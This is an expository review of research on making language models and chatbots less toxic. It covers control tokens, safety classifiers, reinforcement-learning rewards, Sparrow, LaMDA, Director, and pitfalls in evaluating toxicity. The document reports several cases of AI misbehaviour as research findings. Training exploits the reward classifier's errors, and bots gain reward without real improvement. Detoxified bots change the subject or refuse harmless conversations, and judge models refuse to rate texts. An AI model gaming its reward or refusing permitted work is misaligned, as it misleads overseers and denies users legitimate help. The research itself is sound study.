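Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, build directly on the good and bad tokens. Their starting point is a weakness of ordinary language models. Let f be a property of the text, such as whether it comes from Wikipedia or Reddit. The model's prediction of the next token is an average over the possible properties:

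P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(next token | text so far, f) × P(f | text so far)

Whoever writes the prompt can change the last term, and therefore the model's behaviour. If the developer sets f directly, the last term drops out. A control token sets f this way, but it is part of the same token sequence as the prompt, which may be one reason abusive prompts could partly override GOOD.

Castillo and colleagues therefore gave their 3-billion-parameter model a separate network for control signals. The main model can read from this network, but the text can't change its contents. The network takes 844 features that describe the coming passage, rather than two labels, and each feature can be requested or ruled out. They also spliced together passages from different documents, so that the earlier text was little help in predicting what followed and the model had to rely on the signals.

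The finished model was easier to steer than comparable open models with prompts or shifted activations, and it resisted prompts designed to undo the steering. A smaller, 400-million-parameter version also beat an ordinary model of the same size and training, which is better evidence that the design caused the improvement. The features are general, so a developer doesn't have to decide before pretraining to control toxicity.

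### Does the result hold for larger models?

No one in this line of work has repeated Korbak and colleagues' full comparison on a large model. Labels reduced toxicity at 1.3 billion parameters, and the effects of changing pretraining data persisted through later training at 6.9 billion. But those experiments didn't compare labelling sentences from the start of pretraining with using reinforcement learning afterwards.

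Korbak and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are more resistant to forgetting their training data, which would make unwanted behavior harder to remove and early feedback more important. Scoring also adds proportionally less computation as the language model grows. Detoxify's classifier is about as large as their language model, and a training step takes about three times as much computation as scoring the same text, so scoring adds about a third to the computation needed for pretraining. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the same classifier would add about 0.6%.

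It is more doubtful that developers need to start at the beginning of pretraining. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last 10% of training before fine-tuning, but Korbak and colleagues' models did clearly worse when feedback came only in the last 10%. The experiments differ in size, data and goal, so they don't directly contradict each other. Still, Tice and colleagues' larger experiment suggests that developers could improve an existing model without repeating all of its pretraining.

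Filtering is still used despite these results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes the safety work on a new model as filtering harmful content from the pretraining data and then doing separate safety training.

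## Training dialogue models with safety classifiers

You can usually recognise an insult on a web page from its words alone, but a chatbot's reply can be inoffensive by itself and offensive as an answer to a particular message. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, give examples from BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot for conversation on any subject. A user wrote that women belong in the home, and the bot answered, "They sure do." Another user described going to the park to take people's things, and the bot answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun." Neither reply contains an offensive word, so a classifier that reads only the reply has almost no evidence that it is offensive.

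Chatbots make this mistake easily because they tend to agree with the other speaker and often copy words from the message they are answering. In conversations that Xu and colleagues collected, bots replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages and to 12.9% of inoffensive ones.

For the same reason, banning words achieves little. When Xu and colleagues blocked every word on a list of offensive terms, a safety classifier still flagged 9.1% of BlenderBot's replies to Reddit posts, down from 10.0%. With a different list, it flagged 7.9%.

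### Classifiers that read the conversation

To get better training data, Xu and colleagues paid crowd workers to chat with bots for 14 turns and try to provoke them. The workers marked each reply as safe or unsafe, and three other people checked the labels. This produced 5,784 conversations with 78,874 messages, about 40% of them offensive.

The table shows how well three classifiers of the same size found offensive messages in held-out conversations. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 100.

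| Training data | Text the classifier reads | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Older collections of offensive messages | Last message | 60.7 |
| The same, plus the new conversations | Last message | 78.3 |
| The same, plus the new conversations | Last message and earlier turns | 80.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training the classifier on people's attempts to provoke a bot. Giving it the earlier turns of the conversation added only 2.5 points. That gain measures how much the classifier used the context, and a person may use it more.

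Dialogue also offers a new source of reward, the user's next message. A laugh or a thank-you suggests that the last reply was good. But the user's pleasure is a poor guide to safety, since someone who makes fun of old people may well like it when the bot joins in.

### Two levels of reinforcement learning

Saleh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to change a chatbot's choice of whole replies as well as its choice of words. Their starting model, VHRED, is older in design than GPT-2 and has three connected networks:

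1. The first reads the words of the latest message.
2. The second updates once per message and keeps track of the conversation. It outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, from which the program draws 600 numbers that act as a rough plan for the reply.
3. The third writes the reply word by word, following the plan.

An ordinary policy gradient adjusts only the probabilities of words. Their method, VHRL, also makes plans more likely if they led to high rewards. It maximises

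α × R × ln p(plan) + β × R × ln π(words | plan)

where α and β set the weight of each level, and R adds up the rewards from the rest of the conversation, counting later ones less. A reply can therefore earn credit for what happens several turns later. The bot's training conversations with its frozen copy stopped after seven messages because longer ones tended to drift off topic.

Saleh and colleagues used five rewards: positive sentiment, asking questions, not repeating earlier words, staying close in meaning to the other speaker's message, and low toxicity. The toxicity score came from a simple classifier trained on 160,000 comments from a Jigsaw competition. It scored the bot's words regardless of whether the reply endorsed an insult.

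#### Toxicity and human ratings

The original model used a swear word in 1.5% of its replies to 10,000 test messages. Training against toxicity cut this rate to less than a third. Word-level REINFORCE lowered the toxicity score as much as VHRL did, probably because toxicity depends heavily on single words. VHRL was better at avoiding repetition, which depends on whole messages.

People recruited online then chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7. The toxicity-only bots and the other three were in separate studies:

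| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relevance to the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, toxicity reward only | 2.71 | 4.12 | 4.06 | 2.55 |
| VHRL, toxicity reward only | 2.76 | 4.58 | 4.34 | 2.64 |
| Original model | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 |
| REINFORCE, all five rewards | 2.89 | 4.47 | 3.67 | 2.80 |
| VHRL, all five rewards | 2.91 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 2.67 |

Saleh and colleagues conclude that only VHRL improved the bot's behaviour while raising people's overall opinion of it. The four ratings add up to 14.49 for VHRL with all five rewards and 14.27 for the original model. They give no margins of error, and a gap this small could easily be due to chance. A safer conclusion is that VHRL did no obvious harm to quality. The results for the combined reward are also weak evidence about detoxification, because low toxicity made up only 5% of that reward, while avoiding repetition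 made up half.

The typical problem with bots trained this way was irrelevance. When a user called the toxicity-trained bot an idiot, it replied, "i'm in my sunroom a lot and it's a big deal to me." A bot trained for positive sentiment used almost the same line to answer "hello!" The original model's relevance rating was no higher, so the training may not have caused the problem, but the toxicity reward did not encourage relevant replies.

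### Learning from logged conversations

Rewards based on the user's reaction need real conversations, because a frozen copy of a bot doesn't react as a person would. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 46,061 pairs of user messages and bot replies. After removing profanity and invalid messages, they trained new bots on the remaining 45,179 pairs. Training offline, on a fixed collection, let them test a bot before the public could talk to it. They mention the risk that people will teach a bot to be abusive, as happened to a Microsoft chatbot in 2016.

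Like ILQL, the training method estimates the future reward for each possible next word. To avoid overestimating rare words, it computes each estimate five times with random parts of the network switched off and keeps the lowest. It also uses KL control, as the 2019 chatbot experiments did.

#### Which rewards matched people's votes

Users could vote individual replies up or down. Jaques and colleagues computed about 30 possible rewards for every reply and kept the ones that were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. The eight they used for training were:

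- positive sentiment in the user's next message
- laughter in the user's next message, such as "ha" or "lol"
- two measures of similarity between the user's message and the bot's reply
- positive sentiment in the bot's reply
- questions from the bot
- two measures of how little the bot repeated itself

Long conversations and specific replies, two common signs of a good chatbot, did not correlate with upvotes. Low toxicity, measured with the classifier of Saleh and colleagues, was a candidate reward but was not among the eight used for training. Perhaps toxic replies were too rare in the filtered data to affect the votes. The project relied on filtering the data, rather than on the reward, to guard against abusive language.

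The KL penalty helped again. On the sum of five ratings, the two bots with it scored 12.2 and 11.3, compared with 8.7 for ordinary offline learning, but the original chatbot scored 16.0. The two KL-controlled bots drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users than the original, so they had learned what the reward measured without improving users' overall ratings. Their diversity rating fell most, from 4.05 to 2.65 and 2.30. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the bots kept to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in a small dataset.

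They also trained bots on one reward at a time. The bot trained to avoid repetition had the highest total, 15.5, and the one trained to sound positive had the lowest, 12.1. The margins are about ±2, so most differences among the other bots mean little. The bot trained directly on votes didn't get more upvotes than other bots, probably because users voted too seldom to provide a useful signal.

### Filtering, control tokens and trained-in replies

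A classifier can also change how a chatbot behaves without reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, most of which work by choosing what the model trains on.

They first filtered the Reddit conversations used for pretraining. One filter removed an example if the classifier flagged either the message or the reply, which kept 70% of the data. Another removed every post by an author if the classifier flagged more than 12% of that author's posts, which kept only 30%. In tests with 400-million-parameter models, the classifier flagged 15.9% of replies from the model trained on unfiltered data, 5.8% with the first filter and 11.1% with the second. Filtering by author worked less well despite removing more data, because many people who are usually polite are sometimes abusive.

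A model trained on filtered conversations may still copy an insult from the user's message, because it has seen no better way to respond.

In ordinary tests, a "safe" control token cut flagged replies from 16.1% to 6.1%, and a "calm" token cut them to 3.8%. But when people judged replies to deliberate provocation, they rated 60.0% safe with the "calm" token and 62.2% with no token. Korbak and colleagues' GOOD token later showed a similar weakness.

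#### Teaching the model to change the subject

The most original method changed the replies in bad examples instead of deleting the examples. If the classifier flagged the message or the reply, the program replaced the reply with one that began "Hey do you want to talk about something else?" and suggested a random harmless topic. The model then trained on the altered conversations as usual and needed no classifier afterwards.

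The alternative was to keep the classifier running alongside the finished chatbot to check both the user's message and the bot's reply. If the classifier flagged either, the program changed the subject. The table compares the approaches on the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. Three people judged the safety of each reply in 180 provocative conversations. Other people read two chats and chose the bot they would rather talk to for a long time.

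| Version of BlenderBot | Safe replies (%) | Preferred to the original (%) | Subject changes in ordinary chat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.0 | – | – |
| Running classifier, older data | 87.2 | 45 | 2.6 |
| Running classifier, adversarial conversations added | 94.4 | 47 | 0.3 |
| Classifier for sensitive topics | 73.3 | 37 | 8.0 |
| Adversarial and topic classifiers together | 96.6 | 51 | 4.8 |
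| Subject changes trained in by fine-tuning | 75.6 | 46 | 0.0 |
| Subject changes trained in from the start | 68.3 | 45 | 0.0 |

Running a classifier was clearly safer than training safe replies into the model. The best single classifier had an advantage because the test conversations came from the same collection effort as its training data. Adding the topic classifier improved the result by only four conversations out of 180, which could be chance.

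The bot became significantly less popular only when it used the topic classifier alone. It then steered away from politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex, which interrupted many harmless conversations. However, a bot that combined the topic classifier with the older safety classifier changed the subject just as often and tied with the original bot, 50% to 50%. Xu and colleagues could not explain this, so it is uncertain how much changing the subject reduces a bot's popularity.

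Training the bot to change the subject seems to have no downside in ordinary chat, but on Reddit it changed the subject in 66.1% of its replies after fine-tuning and in 97.2% when the method was used from the start of pretraining. The classifier flagged only about 30% of the Reddit examples, judging by how many the first filter removed. The model had learned to avoid Reddit-style conversation in general, and it still gave unsafe replies to nearly a third of the provocations.

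Changing the subject was at least better than a bland apology. Xu and colleagues also trained a version of BlenderBot to say "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say" and thank the user for sharing. People preferred the original to this version by 60% to 40%.

### A classifier inside the language model

Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022), in *DIRECTOR*, built the classifier into the chatbot. A language model ends in a layer, called a head, that turns its internal activations into a probability for each possible next token. Director adds a second head, which estimates for each token whether the text would still be safe if that token came next. The program multiplies the two:

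new weight = P(token) × P(safe | token)^γ

It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the model gives an insult a probability of 0.30 and "sorry" 0.05, while the second head rates them 0.2 and 0.9 for safety. With γ = 1, the insult is still more likely, with a weight of 0.060 against 0.045. With γ = 5, the value in their best model, "sorry" is about 300 times as likely as the insult.

GeDi and DExperts steer text in a similar way but run separate models at every step. Director's heads share one network, so it needs little extra time or memory. Training alternates between ordinary conversations for the first head and labelled safe and unsafe text for the second. Each labelled example contains only one token per position, so the second head gets no direct training on the other possible tokens. An optional loss term pulls its estimates for those tokens towards 0.5, meaning "unknown",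 and this improved the results.

Arora and colleagues tested safety on toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions, using a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot. They measured conversation quality by how many words the bot's replies to friendly messages shared with a person's replies, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Method | Replies that a classifier rated safe (%) | Word overlap with human replies | Seconds per reply |
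|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.7 | 0.159 | 0.23 |
| Choosing the safest of several finished replies | 74.6 | 0.153 | 0.25 |
| FUDGE, steering with a separate classifier | 62.8 | 0.154 | 1.99 |
| Director | 90.3 | 0.156 | 0.32 |
| Director with the extra term | 93.3 | 0.158 | 0.29 |

According to the paper's appendix, the method that chose among finished replies used the same classifier that later judged the results. It still reached only 74.6%, which illustrates that choosing among finished replies can't help when all of them are offensive. Director can steer generation away from an insult before the reply is complete.

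People judged fewer replies safe than the classifier did. In a sample of 150 replies from each model, they rated 107 of Director's (71%) and 54 of the original's (36%) as safe. The classifier had therefore overrated the safety of both models by roughly 20 points or more, but both measures showed about the same improvement. People preferred Director's reply 67 times and the original's 17 times, with 66 ties.

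The drawback is that Director's replies can be generically polite. When a user insulted it, Director might apologize and say it hadn't meant to hurt anyone's feelings. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such replies are less relevant to the user's message, though they think this may be a good way to handle abuse. Their quality measure wouldn't detect the problem because they computed it on friendly conversations.

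### LaMDA: filtering the data and the replies

Google's LaMDA, a family of chatbots with up to 137 billion parameters, used safety classification both before and after writing replies. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had crowd workers hold 8,000 conversations with the model, some natural, some on sensitive topics and some meant to provoke unsafe replies. Other workers judged the replies against a list of safety objectives. A reply counted as safe only if, for each objective, at least two of three judges found no violation.

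LaMDA learned to predict these labels itself. After it writes a reply, the program appends the word "UNSAFE" and reads off the probability that the model gives to each rating. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation, and the rating can depend on the user's message as well as the reply. The program drops candidate replies whose predicted safety is below a threshold and ranks the rest by

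3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The last two terms discourage bland replies. Thoppilan and colleagues cite a simple program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok". People rated 70% of its replies sensible, a higher share than some large chatbots achieved. A safety filter alone would pass even more of them.

Google also used the same scores to select training data. From 2.5 million conversation turns, it kept 800,000 that scored well for safety and quality and trained LaMDA further on them. The method's drawbacks are that it discards about two thirds of the data and that the model has to write several candidates for each reply.

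Making the model larger did little for safety on its own, because a larger model imitates the unsafe parts of its data just as closely. This training improved safety significantly, and more so in larger models. People found 92.3% of LaMDA's replies sensible and rated it above crowd workers for interestingness, but it remained well below them on safety.

### Sparrow: a rule classifier and a preference model together

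In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's Sparrow, a 70-billion-parameter chatbot, with a single reward that combined a safety classifier and human preferences. They trained Sparrow to answer questions, and it could search the web for evidence.

They wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening," instead of using a single definition of toxicity. Participants were each given one rule, tried to make the bot break it, and then reported whether it had. They trained a classifier on these reports. Given a conversation and a rule, it estimates the probability that the bot broke the rule at any point. Because the rule is part of the input, one classifier covers all the rules. Its training data come from conversations with the same bot it will help to train.

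The preference model learned from people's choices between possible replies, as in RLHF. Glaese and colleagues added a reply from an unrelated conversation to each comparison so that the model would learn to penalize off-topic answers. This discourages the changes of subject common in earlier safe chatbots.

The reward was the average rule score plus the preference score, with smaller terms for valid and concise replies. The two main scores have different ranges, so the program first subtracted each one's running mean and divided by its running standard deviation. This matters because one violation barely lowers an average over 23 rules. If a reply has a 10% chance of complying with one rule and is certain to comply with the other 22, its average is still 0.96. Training used REINFORCE with a baseline and a KL penalty.

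#### Preferences alone made the bot less safe

Glaese and colleagues trained versions of the bot with different rewards and conversations. Training on preferences alone made people like the answers much more, but the bot also broke more rules under provocation. Adding either the rule score or provocative conversations to the training reduced the violations. The version with both broke the fewest rules, and people still liked its answers much more than the original model's.

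The final Sparrow model broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. The best results came from combining reinforcement learning with using the same two models to choose among eight candidate replies.

A bot that always says "I can't answer that" would break no rules, so the rule score alone encourages refusal. The preference score counteracts this by rating refusals low. But it can also reward violations, and compliance did not improve for five rules: those against stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The rule against insults is the closest to what a toxicity classifier measures.

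Glaese and colleagues suggest three reasons. They had collected less data on these rules to protect the participants' well-being. The bot could often find web pages, including forum posts, that supported a bad answer. And many of the people who compared replies had never worked on the rules, so they may have chosen rule-breaking answers without knowing it.

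## Checking whether the text is less toxic and still good

A lower toxicity score may mean that a model insults people less often, or only that it now writes text the classifier misjudges. Even a real improvement can cost the model fluency, variety or the ability to write about some groups of people. No single test covers all of this. The table lists the main checks in the order in which an experimenter would usually run them:

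| Check | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Toxicity score from the training classifier | Errors that training has learned to exploit |
| Toxicity score from another classifier | Errors that the two classifiers share |
| Human ratings | Toxic output that is too rare to turn up in a small sample |
| Fluency, usually measured by perplexity | Repetition |
| Diversity | Nonsense, or one good sentence repeated for every prompt |
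| Ability on other tasks | Loss of topics and dialects that the tasks don't contain |
| Coverage of groups and dialects | Topics that the model can still predict but no longer writes about |

### Which classifier does the testing

Testing a model with the classifier that trained it shows how well the optimisation worked, but not necessarily how much the text improved. A text's score combines its real toxicity with the classifier's error, and training lowers the sum of the two.

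Suppose real toxicity and error vary by the same amount from text to text, follow bell curves and are unrelated. If training favours low-scoring texts until the average score has dropped by 4 points, only 2 points of the drop are real on average. The other 2 come from texts that the classifier wrongly scores too low. A second classifier measures the real 2 points plus whatever part of the error it shares with the first:

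| Test classifier | Correlation between its errors and the training classifier's | Measured drop | Real drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| A different one that learned from similar labels | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| An independent one | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The published results for Quark and its PPO baseline belong in the first row because Lu and colleagues used Perspective as both the reward and the test. According to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used Perspective both to evaluate their models' output and to cut harmful training data.

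Switching from Perspective to Detoxify only moves an experiment to the second row, because both learned from Jigsaw's comments.

The 2026 detoxification experiment by Hu and colleagues shows that a test classifier also has to be accurate on the text it scores. After standard PPO, the model's average toxicity was 0.20% by the reward classifier, 0.85% by Detoxify's "original" model and 6.98% by the Danish classifier. The Danish classifier's errors on English text are probably unrelated to the reward classifier's, but there is little reason to trust its English scores.

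The choice of toxicity classifier affected the finer comparisons. Hu and colleagues tested three ways of selecting which continuations to learn from. One of them ended with at least twice the toxicity of the other two when measured with the Danish classifier, but the three were too close to separate when measured with the two English classifiers trained on Jigsaw's comments.

### What people thought of the high-scoring texts

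*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, which Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, compared Perspective's scores with human ratings before and after detoxification. They trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and made it less toxic in three ways:

- They filtered the training text by Perspective score.
- They steered the model with PPLM.
- They filtered the output with a BERT classifier trained on Civil Comments. The program drew up to four continuations and stopped at the first with a toxicity score below 0.01. If none qualified, it returned the one with the lowest score.

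The first two columns of figures show the toxicity probability Perspective assigned, with 25 continuations per prompt. The last column shows how well Perspective's ranking of the texts matched people's ranking, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be no agreement.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
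| Strictest filter on training text (0.05) | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Both filters and PPLM | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.49 |

Welbl and colleagues had at least three people judge whether each of 300 continuations per method added toxicity to its prompt. Detoxified models produce few high-scoring texts, so the researchers included more of these in the sample and gave each one less weight in the average. For example, if texts scoring above 0.75 make up 1% of the output but 15% of the sample, each one gets a fifteenth of the weight it would have in a random sample.

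On average, human raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic, and they generally gave lower toxicity scores to the methods with lower Perspective scores. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, they found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest measures, most high-scoring texts were false positives. For example, an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons scored 0.95.

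These two findings are compatible. Take an invented set of 1,000 texts, of which 100 are toxic. The classifier flags 80 of the toxic ones and 18 harmless ones. Detoxification then removes most of the toxic texts that the classifier can recognise:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 80 | 4 |
| Toxic but not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless but flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Share of flagged texts that are toxic | 82% | 18% |

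The number of toxic texts has fallen from 100 to 24. But the classifier misses most of the remaining toxic texts, and most of its remaining flags are mistakes, so lowering the score further would mainly remove harmless text.

In the DeepMind experiment, much of that harmless text seems to have been about minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, the figure among high-scoring continuations was 30.2%. One researcher read 50 continuations and judged about a third to be false positives, a third toxic and a third unclear.

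There is least evidence for the strongest treatment, which combines all three methods, because only three of its rated texts scored 0.75 or more. The correlation between Perspective scores and human ratings also doesn't fall steadily as methods are added, since adding PPLM raised it.

#### The limits of human ratings

People don't fully agree about what is toxic. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among DeepMind's raters was 0.49 for the original model's text. The rating instructions left several cases open, such as neutral reports of violence, quoted insults, sarcasm and rudeness towards Nazis.

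Toxicity is harder to judge in short samples. A 20-token continuation may contain too little context, and cutting it off mid-word can leave an accidental "ass" that triggers the classifier. Welbl and colleagues therefore gave raters up to 100 tokens and removed unfinished sentences. Perspective and human raters tended to agree more on longer texts.

Rare failures are hard to measure by hand, as the tie between Quark and DAPT suggested. Including more high-scoring texts in the sample helps find insults that the classifier recognises, but not those it misses. If 95% of a model's output falls in the lowest quarter of the scale and 105 of the rated texts come from there, each of those texts represents about 0.9% of all output. A single insult that the classifier missed then changes the estimated rate by almost a percentage point.

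Rating toxic text is also unpleasant work. In DeepMind's survey, 62% of the raters said that it affected their well-being more negatively than similar tasks without toxic language.

### Fluency and diversity

Perplexity can measure coverage as well as fluency. To measure coverage, researchers compute the policy's own perplexity on human-written text. A rise means that the policy has become worse at predicting that kind of text.

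As a measure of fluency, perplexity rewards predictable text. Compare these two texts of twelve words each:

- **A:** "I love it. I love it. I love it. I love it."
- **B:** "My uncle kept bees, distrusted telephones and wrote every letter in green."

Suppose the scoring model gives each of the first three words of text A a probability of 0.05. By then the pattern is clear, and it gives each of the other nine a probability of 0.9. Text B is full of small surprises, so let each word have a probability of 0.02. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per word (the geometric mean). Diversity is the number of different word pairs per word, as in the Quark results:

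| Text | Perplexity | Different word pairs | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 3 | 0.25 |
| B | 50 | 11 | 0.92 |

The repetitive text scores far better than the good sentence on perplexity but worse on diversity. Diversity alone would be no better as a test than perplexity alone, since randomly shuffling the words of text B would leave its diversity score at 0.92. The shuffled version would probably have high perplexity, so each measure can detect some failures that the other misses.

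Neither detects a policy that writes text B after every prompt. Each continuation would look varied on its own, but they would all be the same sentence. Detecting this requires counting word pairs across many continuations together or comparing the continuations with one another.

Perplexity also penalizes uncommon dialects. Before any detoxification, DeepMind's model had a perplexity of about 252 on tweets in African American English (an average loss of 5.53 nats per token) and about 118 on tweets in White-Aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans (4.77 nats). If such a model were used to measure fluency, a policy could improve its score just by avoiding African American English.

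*UniDetox* (2025) illustrates why toxicity figures should be reported alongside diversity. One of its baselines placed a safety instruction before each prompt. This reduced toxicity slightly on OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, but didn't work on two other models. The instruction also made the output much less diverse.

Researchers sometimes use diversity to remove bad samples before anyone rates them. PPLM occasionally produces degenerate text, so Welbl and colleagues discarded samples whose average diversity, over single words, pairs and triples, was below 0.5. Their raters then found PPLM's continuations at least as consistent with the prompt as the original model's. This result probably overstates the quality of PPLM's raw output, because the most repetitive samples had been removed.

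### Ability on other text and tasks

Fluent output doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its abilities. DeepMind's raters called 97% to 98% of continuations comprehensible under every method. Yet filtering the training text clearly weakened the model on LAMBADA, the last-word test. The table also gives loss per token on web documents, where lower is better:

| Model | LAMBADA accuracy (%) | Loss, documents scoring below 0.1 | Loss, documents scoring 0.5 or more |
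|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 50.1 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 48.5 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 43.9 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 34.9 | 2.47 | 3.52 |
| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 41.9 | 2.55 | 2.91 |

The model did only slightly worse on LAMBADA with the mildest filter, but with the strictest it did worse than an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. A short continuation can read well even if the model has become worse at following a long passage.

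The higher loss on toxic documents is partly intended, but a model trained on less abuse may also be less useful for recognising it. After filtering, the F1 score of a toxicity classifier that uses the language model's internal activations fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.73.

### Dialects and identity terms

Toxicity classifiers tend to score some harmless language too high. In DeepMind's sample of tweets, Perspective scored 27.9% of those in African American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in White-Aligned English.

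This gap alone doesn't prove bias, since the tweets might differ in content. Welbl and colleagues ran a more informative test, using the tweets as prompts and measuring the toxicity of the original model's continuations. According to Perspective, the toxicity probability was 0.72 after prompts in African American English and 0.59 after the others. Human raters saw no clear difference, with average toxicity of 0.11 (standard error 0.04) and 0.10 (standard error 0.02). After strict filtering, Perspective still showed a gap (0.22 against 0.14), and the raters again saw no clear difference.

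#### Perplexity as detoxification gets stronger

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured how such errors affect a detoxified model. (This is a different Xu from the one in the BlenderBot experiments.) They applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter to a medium-sized GPT-2. All four methods used the Civil Comments data.

They then measured perplexity on three sets of non-toxic tweets. One set was in White-Aligned English, and another had the same content in African American English. The third mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

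Perplexity rose on tweets in White-Aligned English, tweets in African American English, and tweets that mentioned minorities, but it rose more on the last two. With PPLM, it grew by a factor of 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Some of the increase across all three sets probably came from moving from news comments to tweets.

Xu and colleagues also varied the strength of GeDi. Without GeDi, GPT-2's perplexity was about 3 times as high on African American English as on White-Aligned English. At the strongest setting in this test, it was almost 400 times as high. Perplexity grows exponentially with loss, so the gap in loss rose from about 1.1 to 6 nats per token. GeDi's default strength made perplexity nearly infinite, so they used a hundredth of that strength for the main comparison.

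Crowd workers also compared each method's continuations with GPT-2's for 50 prompts in each dialect. All methods reduced toxicity, but continuations of prompts in African American English were consistently worse in topic, fluency and style than continuations of prompts in White-Aligned English. Every detoxified model tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Identity terms are common in abusive comments, and raters who don't know a dialect may mistake it for abuse. Users may then have to change how they write to get good answers. Xu and colleagues also cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

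#### Which groups lost most

DeepMind found the same pattern on Wikipedia sentences. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering the training text raised the loss more on the sentences about female actors. The original model also had a lower loss on text about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on text about European Americans (3.68), yet filtering raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans. Checking only the groups that the original model handles badly could therefore miss these increases.

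Average loss can also hide extreme bias. Imagine an output filter that rejects nearly every text about women and lets one through in 100 million attempts. Welbl and colleagues proved that if a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the loss on a document of n tokens by at most

−ln(ε) / n

per token. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and 100 tokens, the limit is 18.4 / 100, or 0.18 nats. The model would practically never write about women, but its loss on such text would barely rise. A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small gap doesn't show that bias is absent. A better test is to sample many continuations and count how often each group appears, and in what context.

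#### Do these results apply to reinforcement learning?

Both studies mainly tested filtering and steering. Neither trained a model by reinforcement learning, so applying their results to PPO or Quark is an inference.

The inference is reasonable, because an unfairly low reward makes the affected text rarer even with a KL penalty. But the size of the effect could be quite different, since PPO and Quark raised the perplexity of GPT-2's output much less than GeDi and PPLM did. Faal and colleagues found little change in perplexity for most identity groups after PPO, but they used Wikipedia prompts, so their results don't show what happened to dialects.

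### Would a better classifier solve the problem?

Welbl and colleagues argue that the trade-off between toxicity and coverage isn't inevitable, since a less biased classifier could ease it. Their results support this, because people found no difference in toxicity between continuations in the two dialects. A classifier that matched those judgements would not have penalized one dialect more than the other.

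Some of the harm may also have come from how they used Perspective. They removed training documents that scored as little as 0.05, though they describe a threshold of 0.7 to 0.9 as advisable for moderating comments. Google's efforts to reduce bias concentrate on high scores, so those efforts may help least with the low scores that a strict filter relies on. Reinforcement learning with log-odds as the reward also relies on these low scores.

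Xu and colleagues are more cautious. They favour better instructions for raters and more detailed labels, but note that these cost more. They also note that methods for training fair classifiers on biased data were still far from perfect. A better classifier also can't supply what the original model lacked, and pretraining data can contain very little African American English (about 0.07% of documents in C4).

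### Classifiers and model judges in 2025 and 2026

Recent tests suggest that the older classifiers perform poorly on modern text. In *Optimus* (2025), which tested toxicity detection in conversations, Perspective reached an average F1 of 70% and OpenAI's moderation service 74.5%, both below classifiers built on Llama 2. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a benchmark for recognising toxic text and its targets, Perspective was no more accurate than random guessing. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, reports that Perspective has trouble with sarcasm and metaphor and tends to give longer texts lower scores.

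Researchers increasingly use large language models to judge toxicity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration, compared two such judges with human ratings. GPT-4.1-nano's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ratings, and a small Gemma model's had a correlation of 0.72. The study chose Gemma because GPT-4.1-nano cost almost ten times as much. These correlations are high enough for comparing large groups of texts, but they leave about 40% to 50% of the variation in human ratings unexplained.

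On the *TRuST* benchmark, smaller models trained to detect toxicity did slightly better than large language models given instructions. A language model used as a judge may also refuse to rate harmful text, according to the 2025 survey. If an experimenter drops those cases, the average excludes the worst output, so the number of refusals belongs in the results.

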